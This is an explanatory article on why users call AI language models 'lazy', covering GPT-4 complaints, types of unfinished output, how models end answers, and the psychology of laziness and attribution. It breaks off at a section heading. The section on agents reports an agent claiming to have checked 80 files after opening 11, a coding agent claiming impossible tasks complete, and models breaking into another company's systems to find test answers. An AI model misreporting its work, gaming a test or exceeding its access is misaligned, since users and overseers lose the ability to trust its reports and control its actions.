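# Laziness as a description of AI systems

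## What users call laziness in a language model

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes answers to typed requests. People use these models to draft documents, write code and work through lists, often through chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many users call a model lazy when it returns less than they asked for and they believe it could have done the whole job. They may be complaining about a list that stops halfway, a program with gaps in it, or advice on how to do a task when they wanted the task done. Journalists picked up the word from users, OpenAI has used it in quotation marks in a product announcement, and some researchers now measure what they call "laziness".

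### The GPT-4 complaints of 2023 and 2024

The word came into wide use in late November 2023, when people who had used GPT-4 for months through the paid version of ChatGPT began to post examples of work it no longer finished. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported that the startup founder Matthew Wensing asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, and the model at first suggested that he try a different tool. When he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it gave him a few examples to use as a template for writing the rest himself. Digital Trends reported that Rohit Krishnan got abridged answers where he had earlier got detailed ones. It also reported that the app developer Nick Dobos asked for the game Pong and got code with placeholders and to-do notes, and got more of them after he told the model to leave them out.

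Wensing's summary was that GPT had become "more resistant to doing tedious work". This goes well beyond his two examples, because it describes an attitude towards a class of tasks and implies that dull requests will get worse results than interesting ones.

OpenAI replied on 8 December 2023 from ChatGPT's account on X, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced in full. The company acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the change, and promised to look for a fix. In a second post that day, it explained that differences in a model's behaviour can be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" (a prompt is the text of a request), and that customers and staff may take a long time to notice. It clarified that it was not suggesting the model had changed itself since 11 November. On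 that account, the November version could have been worse than its predecessor at some requests and no worse at others, and users could have noticed the difference only later. In further posts, which The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* summarised, the company added that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in personality, writing style and how often they refuse requests.

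Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this, and people offered competing explanations. Two OpenAI employees attributed some cases to a known software bug. Matsakis pointed out that shorter answers save OpenAI money, though she found no evidence of a deliberate policy. Another explanation, the unproven "winter break hypothesis", was that the model had learned from its training text to do less work in December, as people do.

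On 25 January 2024 came the update. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a revised GPT-4 Turbo, the newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, which the company said would complete tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and which it meant to reduce cases of "laziness" where the model "doesn't complete a task". OpenAI gave no cause for the original problem. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, covered a further software update that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 4 February. (Nagpaul credits Altman with the December posts as well, but they came from the ChatGPT account.)

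One outside check of the January model exists, with mixed results. Aider, a tool that lets programmers edit their files with the help of a language model, already had a benchmark of 89 coding tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo tended to leave placeholders. According to aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the new model scored worse than the November one when the tool asked for edits in one format and better when it asked for them in an older format. The title is based on the first format, which gave the best results for both models. So whether OpenAI's claim held depended on the edit format, and the benchmark covered only one narrow type of coding task. The next release, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision in April, did worse again. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) describes it as "much more prone" to lazy coding than the earlier preview models.

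### The complaint in 2026

Those models are long out of date, but users still make the complaint. On 26 August 2026, someone who had used Perplexity, an AI search service, for three years wrote on Reddit that it "has gotten lazy" and that its answers had become much shorter. The quotation comes from The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a round-up on a site devoted to the drawbacks of AI, which warns that it is not a survey and that forum complaints over-represent annoyed users. In a poll of more than 1,200 readers that the technology magazine Android Authority ran in autumn 2026, over 60% said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*, a Czech report on the poll, mentions complaints of short answers and unfinished tasks, and notes that the voters had selected themselves.

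Such reports are weak evidence that any model has changed. Two days before the Perplexity item, the same site published The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026), in which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT objected that their models had become too wordy, whereas the later round-up reported that Claude had become terse. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports that Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The GPT-4 episode falls inside that period, so part of the discontent of those months may have come from rising expectations. However, the votes measure dissatisfaction in general, not unfinished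 work specifically, and rising expectations can't explain why a model left a placeholder in a file.

### Five kinds of unfinished work

Complaints about laziness cover several things that a user can receive instead of the requested work, which are worth separating because they may have different causes.

Truncated output stops early or leaves out parts of what was requested. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, define laziness in roughly this way and tested for it with three long or many-part requests. Asked for eight challenges in AI alignment, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave five. Asked for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words, and 988 when the researchers told it to be exhaustive and allowed more variation in its word choice. The same changes slightly shortened its answer on alignment challenges, from 299 words to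 269. The test was small and the model dates from 2024, so the figures illustrate the behaviour but are weak evidence of how common it is now. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies the label "task laziness" to a habit that the researchers deliberately trained into a model, which sometimes stops after the first few items when given a list of 8 to 14.

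A placeholder is a comment or phrase that stands in for work not done, such as "rest of the code here". A reader who skims may miss it, since the output can still have a proper beginning and end. aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark that detects placeholders. Each task asks the model to move a piece of code out of its surroundings without otherwise changing it. A script then compares the size of the moved piece with the original, because replacing the body with a placeholder makes the piece too small. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in 12 of the 89 tasks. The number fell to 4 when the model was asked to write its edits as a unified diff (a standard notation that lists removed and added lines).

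Sometimes the model tells the user how to do a task instead of doing it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, compared a session from July 2023 with one from that November. According to Digital Trends, he concluded that GPT-4 still had the knowledge but now explained how to fix his code, whereas before it had fixed the code itself. Such an answer can be long, correct and useful to someone who wanted a lesson, but it doesn't do what the user asked.

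Declining means replying that the model cannot or will not do the task. Users in 2023 counted this as laziness too. Nagpaul describes ChatGPT falsely saying that it could not browse the internet, then browsing after the user typed "yes you can". Other refusals follow from a rule. In The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026), the free version of Claude would not draw Sonic the Hedgehog because the character is under copyright, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all drew him. The same round-up reports that Claude was blocked from reproducing a book of poetry that had entered the US public domain on 1 January 2026. A commenter there blamed a copyright filter that nobody had updated. If he is right, the refusal came from the filter rather than from the model's judgement of the task.

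The newest kind is shallow work by agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools and can open files, run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, repeats a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and correct. The agent delivered a full report saying all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. This is a single third-hand anecdote, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its Codex coding agent sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, and complaints of early stopping and shallow effort in Claude Code led to a public dispute in April 2026. Shallow work of this kind is harder to detect than a cut-off list, where the user can count the items, because the report looks complete and the user would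 have to read the log of the agent's actions to find what it skipped.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, told Nolan that reward hacking is "a sort of 'laziness'". Reward hacking means finding a way to score well without doing the intended work. In one of the article's examples, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems to look for the answers to a test, so the word is not limited here to models that do too little.

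### How a model produces and ends an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The answer ends when the software picks a special stop token, which it chooses the same way as any other token. No separate step compares the answer with the request, unless the model writes out such a comparison as more tokens.

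Models learn when to stop in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. The resulting model, called a base model, continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples. When asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, one base model replied with another question, like the next one in an exercise book. Coding requests that ended with the marks that close a block of code often got an empty reply, which most users would consider very lazy. This probably happened because those marks tend to come at the end of documents in the training text, and the researchers had to delete the marks before they could test the models.

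The second stage is post-training, which shapes the model into an assistant using example answers and ratings of its replies from people or other programs. Post-training makes some reply lengths and endings more likely than others.

Several things outside the trained model also affect how long an answer is. The provider usually places a system prompt, a set of instructions that users seldom see, ahead of the user's message. In 2023 Mollick noted that ChatGPT's mobile version gave shorter answers than the web version because it used a different prompt style. An output cap also limits the number of tokens in an answer, and an answer that reaches the cap breaks off, even in mid-sentence.

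Developers who call a model from their own software can often tell these endings apart. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels returned with Claude's answers, including separate ones for an answer that ended naturally, an answer that reached the developer's token limit, a refusal, and a conversation that filled the context window (the most text the model can take in at once). The label for a natural ending means only that the model finished its turn, so a list that the model ends after five of eight items gets the same label as a full list.

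Many current models write out long reasoning before the visible answer, and a setting controls how much. Choosing that setting is an ordinary decision about cost and speed. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, passes on Anthropic's advice to run most tasks on its Opus 5.5 model at medium effort. But reasoning uses tokens, and when it shares a fixed budget with the answer, it can leave too few for the answer. In the study *Same question, different history* (2026), which put questions to a range of models, glm-5.1 returned a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, because it often spent the whole budget on reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the figure rose to about 95%. Someone who saw only the empty or broken answers could easily have called the model lazy, although it had run out of tokens by reasoning too much.

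### From an unfinished answer to a lazy model

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires, moods and character traits, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Psychologists call a judgement about the cause of someone's behaviour an attribution. Calling a model lazy is an attribution, whereas calling its answer incomplete is a description that anyone can check by counting the items or reading the code. Calling a person lazy means roughly that they could have done the work and were expected to, but held back because they did not want to make the effort.

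Users often have good evidence that a model could have done the work. GPT-4o wrote its 988 words when pressed, and in 2023 Matsakis distinguished between what ChatGPT was still able to do and what it did with the prompts people were giving it. Evidence that a model was unwilling is much harder to find, since a bug, a cap, a brief system prompt and a trained habit of stopping early can all produce the same half-finished list. Calling the model "lazy" might still add something to "the answer was incomplete" if it helped users predict the next response, for example that a duller task will get a shorter answer or that a firm reminder will help.

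## What laziness means when said of a person

The psychiatrist and philosopher Neel Burton writes in *How to Go From Lazy to Idle* (2014) that lazy people can do something they ought to do, but the effort puts them off. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *The many faces of laziness* (2024) that they must lack a standard excuse, such as depression. Together, the two accounts give five conditions for being lazy about a task: the person could do it, others can fairly expect them to do it, they hold back effort, they do so because the effort is unwelcome, and they have no good excuse.

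People usually mean this when they call someone lazy, but the word has other uses. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the word's uses have only a family resemblance, with no feature common to all of them. He describes people who can't summon the effort to do what they think best, and people who spend too little time working. He also describes people who find effort a constant struggle even when they make it, and people who convince themselves that a task isn't worth doing so they don't have to see themselves as shirking.

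### The five conditions

A person is lazy for leaving a task undone only if he was able to do it. A novice mechanic whose boss expects him to rebuild a gearbox might leave it alone because he dislikes the look of the job. If he couldn't have done it anyway, he wasn't lazy about the gearbox, though he may have been lazy about his training. *The Conception of Laziness and the Characterisation of Others as Lazy* (Madsen, 2018) describes how schools in the early twentieth century often blamed poor results on moral failings such as laziness. Alfred Binet developed his intelligence scale of 1905 partly in response, hoping that pupils with real difficulties would get help instead of blame. A teacher had some reason to think that a pupil with a low score couldn't do the work, but laziness remained a possible explanation when a pupil with a good score did badly in school.

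The second condition is that the effort can fairly be expected of the person. A volunteer at a food bank goes home after her Saturday shift because she has had enough of lifting boxes. She could have stayed another hour, but nobody had a claim on that hour, so she isn't lazy and needs no excuse. People can nearly always do more, and the Oxford ethicist Katrien Devolder points out in *Why being 'lazy' at work may be a good thing* that if falling short of one's maximum were enough, everyone would be lazy most of the time. People disagree about what makes an expectation fair. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that if the standard is whatever a society considers normal, someone could work few enough hours to be lazy among strict Protestants but not among the surfers of Malibu. He suspects that critics usually have a moral standard in mind, such as supporting oneself or contributing to the common good.

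To be lazy, a person must also hold back effort. A salesman who hates phoning strangers but makes every call on his list has not held back effort, even if he sells nothing. He might still call himself lazy by inclination, and Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that this makes sense, since people who find every effort a struggle can use willpower to behave just like everyone else.

Whether a person is lazy also depends on their motive for holding back effort. A clerk whose manager has told her to keep letters brief sends a customer three lines when the customer could fairly expect a page. She held back effort to follow the instruction, which also gives her an excuse. If the instruction didn't apply to this customer and she should have known that, she would have no good excuse. People might then call her careless or too obedient, but still not lazy, because she was trying to follow the instruction.

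A nurse at the end of a double shift leaves some routine notes for the morning. She could have written them, and her ward expected them, but she couldn't face another twenty minutes of work. Her exhaustion is a good excuse, so few people would call her lazy. Devolder considers the lack of a good excuse the crucial condition for laziness. On her account, someone who does less than their job requires because they can't be bothered is lazy, but someone who limits their effort because of a chronic illness is not.

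An outsider can often check what a person was able to do, what others expected and how much work they did. Motives and excuses are harder to see, so they are the most likely source of mistakes in judging whether someone is lazy.

### Fatigue, refusal and other neighbours

Several other words describe people who do less than they might, or who would like to. The table compares each with the five conditions.

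| Term | Meaning | What it lacks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after exertion | The absence of a good excuse and, in severe cases, the ability | Recovery with rest |
| Boredom | Finding a task dull | Withheld effort, since bored people often carry on | Dislike of the dullness, even when the task is easy |
| Reluctance | Not wanting to do something | Withheld effort, since reluctant people often comply | Nothing, and the motive can be anything |
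| Refusal | Openly declining | The motive of avoiding effort, in many cases | An open "no", often with a reason |
| Procrastination | Putting off a task at a cost to oneself | A lasting failure to do the task | An intention to finish it |
| Economy of effort | Spending less effort where more would gain little | The absence of a good excuse | A better use for the effort, or too small a gain from spending it |
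| Strategic underperformance | Doing worse than one can to bring about a further result | The motive of avoiding effort, in most cases | A further goal, and usually concealment |

Burton distinguishes procrastinators from lazy people partly by their motive. He thinks procrastinators put off a task to avoid the feelings that come with it, such as boredom or resentment at filling in a tax return, but eventually finish it. Delaying a tax return until all the figures are in isn't procrastination, because the delay has a purpose.

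Economy of effort is the hardest of these to tell apart from laziness, because an economical person may also dislike the effort they save. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* reports that people choosing a film made little effort when all the options were attractive and more when only a few were. It describes this as a reasonable response to costs and benefits, since a careful search gains little when any choice will do. Devolder gives the example of someone who automates repetitive tasks to make time for creative ones. Bill Gates, whom Lippert-Rasmussen quotes, says he prefers to give a hard job to a lazy person, who will find an easy way to do it. Such a person dislikes effort but still gets the job done, so by the five conditions they aren't lazy about it.

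Strategic underperformance can also overlap with laziness. Someone who washes the clothes badly so that nobody will ask them to do it again is both lazy and underperforming on purpose, because their aim is to avoid effort. But a boxer who throws a fight for money isn't lazy, and he may work hard at making his defeat look real.

### Lazy acts and lazy people

The five conditions apply to one person and one task, while calling someone a lazy person describes a lasting tendency. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated laziness as a disposition to behave in a certain way, and called an act lazy because it showed that disposition. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that someone who is not a lazy person can still do something lazy. Most of his own definitions concern what a person often does or feels.

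If a colleague was lazy about one report, you can infer little about the next, but if he is a lazy person, you can expect more poor reports. Even then, his laziness may not extend to other kinds of work. Aesop's grasshopper gathers no food for the winter but plays the fiddle all summer, and Burton thinks that what a supposedly lazy child works at unprompted may show the child's passion.

### The dispute over whether "lazy" explains anything

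Madsen doubts that the word explains much. His theoretical paper draws on the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who argued that people turn to stories when someone breaks an expectation. If a student hands in an essay late, "she was lazy" is a story that everyone in the culture recognises, and people can accept it without checking whether it is true.

Madsen tests the idea on two versions of a case in which a student hands in an essay late. In one, her grandfather has just died, and most people would say she lacked motivation rather than call her lazy. In the other, she was playing computer games, and most people would call her lazy. Madsen then asks why she preferred the games. Perhaps she was lonely and found comfort in playing with friends online. He argues that stopping at "lazy" puts all the responsibility on the student and leads a teacher to overlook circumstances that might call for help.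 He calls this use of the word a "reductionist explanation". He doesn't estimate how often people who use the word have missed something important.

The social psychologist Devon Price argues in *Laziness Does Not Exist* (2021), a book that grew out of an online essay, that laziness does not exist as a moral failing and that people use the word for physical and psychological problems they have misunderstood. In the essay, Price asks readers to look for the barriers that stopped someone from acting, which exist even if an observer can't see them or doesn't consider them legitimate. One of Price's main examples is depression. As the hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink summarise it in *Episode 103*, a depressed person who sleeps all day and misses deadlines looks lazy from outside, but fighting depression is a full-time job that leaves no energy for anything else.

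By the five conditions, a depressed person has a good excuse, so calling them lazy is a mistake. This is a good reason to use the word less freely, but to show that it never applies, Price would need every case to involve a barrier that excuses the person. Every action has some cause, but some causes don't excuse it, as when someone hands in an essay late because they wanted to play a computer game. Madsen's lonely student is a harder case, because loneliness might partly excuse her, and one can nearly always ask for a further reason behind the last one. Burton says that people whose situation leaves them too hopeless to act may not be truly lazy, then concedes that one could say the same, more or less, of all "lazy" people, because the concept presupposes that a person can choose not to be lazy.

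Some critics want to keep that choice. Gawker's *Laziness Is Fine* objects that if laziness doesn't exist, nobody can choose it, and everyone who does nothing must be the victim of an illness or a social failure. *Laziness does not exist*, a blog post of the same title on an Athabasca University site, suggests instead that "lazy" describes the harmful effect of someone's inaction, which many states of mind can produce, and that harmless inaction is just relaxation. This explains why the word sounds like a complaint. However, it would make the exhausted nurse lazy if her missing notes caused harm, and it means laziness can't explain inaction, since an effect of the inaction can't be its cause.

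### Effort as a cost

Another reply to Price is that the motive in the definition is real and psychologists can measure it. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull stated a "law of less work", which holds that an animal will gradually learn to choose the easier of two courses of action that have been equally well rewarded. Hull had physical work in mind, and for decades psychologists assumed, with little direct testing, that the law also held for thinking.

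Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested the assumption in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010). In their first experiment, 43 people each chose a card from one of two decks 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card 90% of the time, so they could mostly keep doing the same task. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch tasks, which takes more mental effort. Nobody told them about the difference.

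On average, they chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They weren't trying to finish early, because the researchers had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did. Fourteen people made more errors with the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time, so avoiding mistakes can't explain the result either. A later study with over 800 people, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, found a similar average of 65%, though individuals varied considerably. People with higher IQ scores tended to avoid the demanding option slightly more, so the preference isn't simply a sign that people find the work too difficult.

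People will also give up rewards to avoid effort. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* measured how much reward people would give up to do an easier version of a memory task, and found that the amount rose as the task was made gradually harder. Kool and Botvinick (2014) conclude from this kind of research that people dislike exerting mental control in itself and do it reliably only when they have an incentive.

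Whether effort also feels bad is less settled. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies in which 4,670 participants rated their experience of a task on a standard questionnaire. People reported more negative feelings during tasks they rated as more mentally demanding. This held across many kinds of task and on different continents, and they concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. Grund, Roelle and Schmid, in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, consider this conclusion premature. The result rests on the link between one question about effort and one about frustration, and a person can feel frustrated because a task is going badly rather than because it takes effort.

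There is also evidence that effort can become attractive. David and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that had to run back and forth five times to earn food went on to work harder at pressing a lever than rats that had earned it with a single run. They also mention people who say they enjoy thinking hard, and the millions who play chess.

So effort aversion is real, and "she didn't want to make the effort" can be a true explanation of what someone did. But the card players weren't lazy. Nobody expected them to choose the harder deck, and, as *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* points out, they couldn't earn more by doing so. The experiments show that people want to avoid effort, but not whether they would let that stop them from doing something they owed to someone else. Price could accept all these findings and still deny that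 a moral failing lies behind them.

A motive that most people share also can't explain by itself why one student hands in her essay late and another on time. People would have to differ in how strongly they avoid effort, and there is some evidence that they do. Kool and Botvinick found that people who scored higher on self-control avoided demanding tasks less. But David and colleagues note that different tests of willingness to make an effort correlate only weakly. Either the tests are poor, or people who avoid one kind of effort don't necessarily avoid others. Neither possibility supports predicting a person's behaviour from the general statement that they are lazy.

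### Avoiding effort without disliking it

Twelve of the card players said afterwards that they had never noticed one deck switching tasks more often, even after the researchers told them about it. They still chose the easier deck 71% of the time. They may have disliked the harder deck without knowing why, or they may not have disliked it at all. The result doesn't settle which, because a person can feel slightly uncomfortable without knowing the cause, and the researchers picked out these twelve by whether they had noticed a difference between the decks, not by how the task had felt.

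Physical signs don't settle it either. People frown slightly before effort and will sometimes accept pain to avoid it, but *Bumpy ride ahead* explains that neither shows they consciously feel the coming effort as unpleasant. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred gambles that were easier to decide between. Pupil size usually increases with effort, but to the researchers' surprise, it increased more when people made the easier choices.

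Lippert-Rasmussen raises a similar puzzle about a man who stays on the couch because his desires are few and weak and he thinks the couch is the best place for him. If the man has trained himself in Stoic philosophy to want little, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it would be misleading to call him lazy. He is less sure what to say if the man just happens to be like that.

The answer depends on what it means for effort to be "unwelcome". If it means that the person feels some displeasure at the thought of effort, then neither the man on the couch nor an unaware card player who felt nothing avoids effort for the reason laziness requires. *Mental effort and discomfort* gives some support to this reading. People's discomfort during a memory task predicted whether they would be willing to repeat it, but their estimate of the effort it took did not.

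If "unwelcome" means only that the person tends to choose the easier option, both could count, as long as someone could fairly expect more of them. But then the motive is no longer a separate condition, because "he held back effort because the effort was unwelcome" would mean little more than "he tends to hold back effort". Calling him lazy would restate what he did without explaining it.

On a view in between, effort is unwelcome if the person counts it against doing something, whether or not they feel anything. This can be tested by changing the reward for the effort. In their later experiments, Kool and colleagues found that incentives affected how strongly people avoided the demanding option, as one would expect if people were weighing effort against reward. The man on the couch could be lazy in this sense if someone fairly expected him to get up, but this would be hard to test because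 he wants so little that there is not much to offer him.

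## Why people explain unfinished work by laziness

According to Weiner (2018), a psychologist who has studied explanations of success and failure since the 1970s, people look for the cause of an outcome mainly when it is both bad and unexpected. A list that stops halfway is such an outcome for someone who expected a full one. Weiner adds that people explain failure at a task mostly by low ability or lack of effort.

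### Could not or did not try

The study of attribution began with Fritz Heider, who in 1958 described ordinary people as "naive psychologists". Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* explains that they connect the behaviour they see with causes they can't see. Heider thought that people reach a goal only if they are able to and they try. Someone who sees a person fail can therefore infer that at least one of these conditions was missing, but not which.

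Whether people put a failure down to low effort or low ability strongly affects how much they blame the person. Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, asked 20 male university students to imagine that they were teachers who could reward each pupil with up to five gold stars after an exam or punish them with up to five red ones. The students knew each pupil's result, whether the pupil had ability, and whether the pupil had made an effort. Pupils who hadn't tried got less reward and more punishment than those who had. Among those who hadn't tried, the students judged the able ones more harshly than the less able.

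A group of 47 student teachers showed the same pattern. A group of 18 high-school students also marked pupils down for not trying, but the pupils' ability did not significantly affect the marks they gave. The researchers told everyone in advance how hard each pupil had tried, so the experiments show how people judge a lack of effort, not how they detect it.

Weiner argues that people see effort as something a person controls. They get angry at someone who failed for lack of effort, because that person could have tried harder, but they usually sympathize with someone who failed for lack of aptitude. A user who is sure that a model can do a job is like a teacher with an able pupil, which may be why users so often sound annoyed when they call a model "lazy".

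People decide what caused something by comparing cases. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that they attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. If Tom laughs at every comedian, his laughter doesn't depend on the comedian, so people attribute it to Tom. If he laughs at only one, and everyone else laughs at that one too, they attribute it to the comedian. Observers can compare different people, different tasks, or the same person on different occasions. Someone who uses one chatbot every day mostly sees how that chatbot behaves on different occasions.

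### A task finished on Monday and abridged on Tuesday

Suppose a user gives a model 60 postal addresses on Monday and asks for all of them in a standard format. The model returns all 60. On Tuesday he sends 60 similar addresses and gets 12 back, with a note that the rest follow the same pattern. He writes "please do all of them" and gets all 60.

He knows from Monday's answer that the model can do the task. Without it, he might have decided that the task was too hard. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which non-experts blamed failures on the model's limits when the wording of their requests might have been at fault.

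The cause of Tuesday's first answer must then be something that can change overnight. Weiner's *An Attributional Approach for Educational Psychology* classifies ability and task difficulty as relatively stable, and effort and luck as unstable. The file is no harder than Monday's, and the user has no reason to think the model has lost an ability since then, so effort and luck are the remaining explanations.

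The third answer seems to rule out luck. As far as the user can tell, the only thing that changed between the two Tuesday answers was that he insisted. Insisting doesn't improve luck, but it often gets a person who was holding back to do the work. If a clerk had behaved like this, his manager would have good reason to think he could have finished the file the first time and hadn't bothered.

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining* (2026) describes a similar experience with Anthropic's Claude, though with a refusal rather than a shortened answer. The writer wanted help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims, and Claude refused even after several explanations. When the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5, it went along with the story. The writer found this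 worse than a plain refusal and wondered whether Claude had "gotten sick of my pointless questions".

### How random sampling produces the same pattern

A model can produce all three answers to the same request without any change in effort, because the software picks each token partly at random. One early choice may settle the rest of the answer. For example, once an answer contains the words "here are the first few", a short list is likely to follow.

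Suppose the model has an 80% chance of finishing the address file each time, whatever the day and however the user asks. If 100 people try it, about 80 get a full list on Monday. About 16 of those 80 get a short one on Tuesday. When those 16 ask again, about 13 get the full list. Those 13 have seen the pattern that suggests laziness. The reminder appears to have worked four times out of five, although it has no effect in this example.

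Users' habits help to hide this, because people ask again after a bad answer and seldom after a good one. If the 80 people who got a full list on Monday had asked again that day, about 16 would have got a short one, and none of them would have thought that asking twice had made the model lazy.

Real reminders may still have an effect. A follow-up in the same conversation adds the short answer and the complaint to the text the model continues, which changes the probabilities of what comes next. To separate this effect from random variation, one would have to send the original request many times unchanged and many times with the reminder, then compare how often each version gets a full answer. A single retry can't do this, and the GPT-4o essay test can't either, because the researchers changed the instruction and the amount of randomness together.

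Sampling also fits badly among the causes people normally choose from. Weiner sorts causes by whether they lie inside the person, whether they last, and whether the person controls them.

| Cause | Inside the person or system? | Stable? | Under its control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effort | Yes | No | Yes |
| Task difficulty | No | Yes | No |
| Luck | No | No | No |
| Random sampling | Yes | No | No |

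A user who sees the outcome vary while the task stays the same will look for an unstable cause inside the model. Effort is the only one of the four usual causes that fits. Mood is perhaps the closest human equivalent to sampling, since it also comes from within, changes from day to day and is hard to control.

Few users seem to collect the evidence that would correct their belief that the model is lazy. O'Brien and colleagues expected users to be surprised by different answers to the same prompt. They couldn't observe this in 500 programming conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because users rarely repeated a prompt. They also point out that a bad answer can come from the prompt, randomness or the training data, with no obvious way to tell which.

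The Android Authority writer later tested several models and met real resistance in only one of about six conversations. This could be chance, but the writer blamed vague wording and also suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety measures. Six conversations are too few to choose between these explanations.

### Why people see a mind at all

Heider, Weiner and Kelley were mostly explaining how people judge other people. To call a program lazy, someone must first treat it as something that can try. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, especially mental states, to something that isn't human.

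In 2007 the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors that make people more likely to attribute human traits to nonhuman things. The first is that people know far more about themselves and other humans than about anything else, and they use this knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, especially those that look or move like a person. The second is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is a lack of human company. Lonely people describe their pets and gadgets in more human terms.

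The first factor may explain why users blame laziness in particular. A person who had to reformat 60 addresses would find the job easy but dull, and if they stopped at 12, it would probably be because they didn't feel like going on. A user who imagines being in the model's place will easily think of the same reason. Loneliness probably matters less here, since most of the complaints are about work.

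Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the second factor in six studies, reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. In the first two, 49 and 63 students rated how often their computer had problems and how far it seemed to have a mind of its own or its own beliefs and desires. Students whose computers had more problems tended to see more of a mind in them (correlations of 0.52 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Because people whose computers often fail may differ in other ways, the researchers then ran experiments.

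In the first experiment, 32 people each read descriptions of 30 gadgets, half of which were described as predictable and half as unpredictable. For example, some people read that they could program Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal, either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no way to choose. People rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. People also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating them higher on everything.

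Another experiment comes close to the situation of someone retrying a chatbot. At a science museum in Chicago, 55 visitors each put ten yes-or-no questions to what they took to be the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers were random, but one group got five yeses and five noes, another got eight yeses, and the third got eight noes. The even mixture led visitors to see slightly more of a mind in Asimo. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its mind at 1.87, against 1.57 for those who mostly heard yes and 1.26 for those who mostly heard no. Of these two differences, only the one with the mostly-no group was statistically significant.

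People see more of a mind in a robot when they have a reason to predict what it will do. The researchers showed 63 people videos of a robot doing household jobs, such as putting dishes away, and stopped each video before the end. They asked some viewers to predict what the robot would do next and paid them a dollar for each correct answer. These viewers rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, and the others rated it at 1.65, although both groups had watched the same robot. A user who needs a finished document by the afternoon has a similar reason to care about what the model will do next.

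In the last study, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to describe two of these as if they had human minds and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt they understood and could predict the first pair modestly better, but the study didn't test whether their predictions were right. Calling a model lazy could therefore make a user feel that they understand it, even if the word doesn't help them predict what it will do.

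All these ratings of mind stayed near the bottom of the scale. The experiments show that unpredictability makes people see more of a mind in a machine, but they don't show a large effect, and none of them measured judgements of effort or laziness. They also used gadgets and robots that produced little or no language.

### What chatbots add

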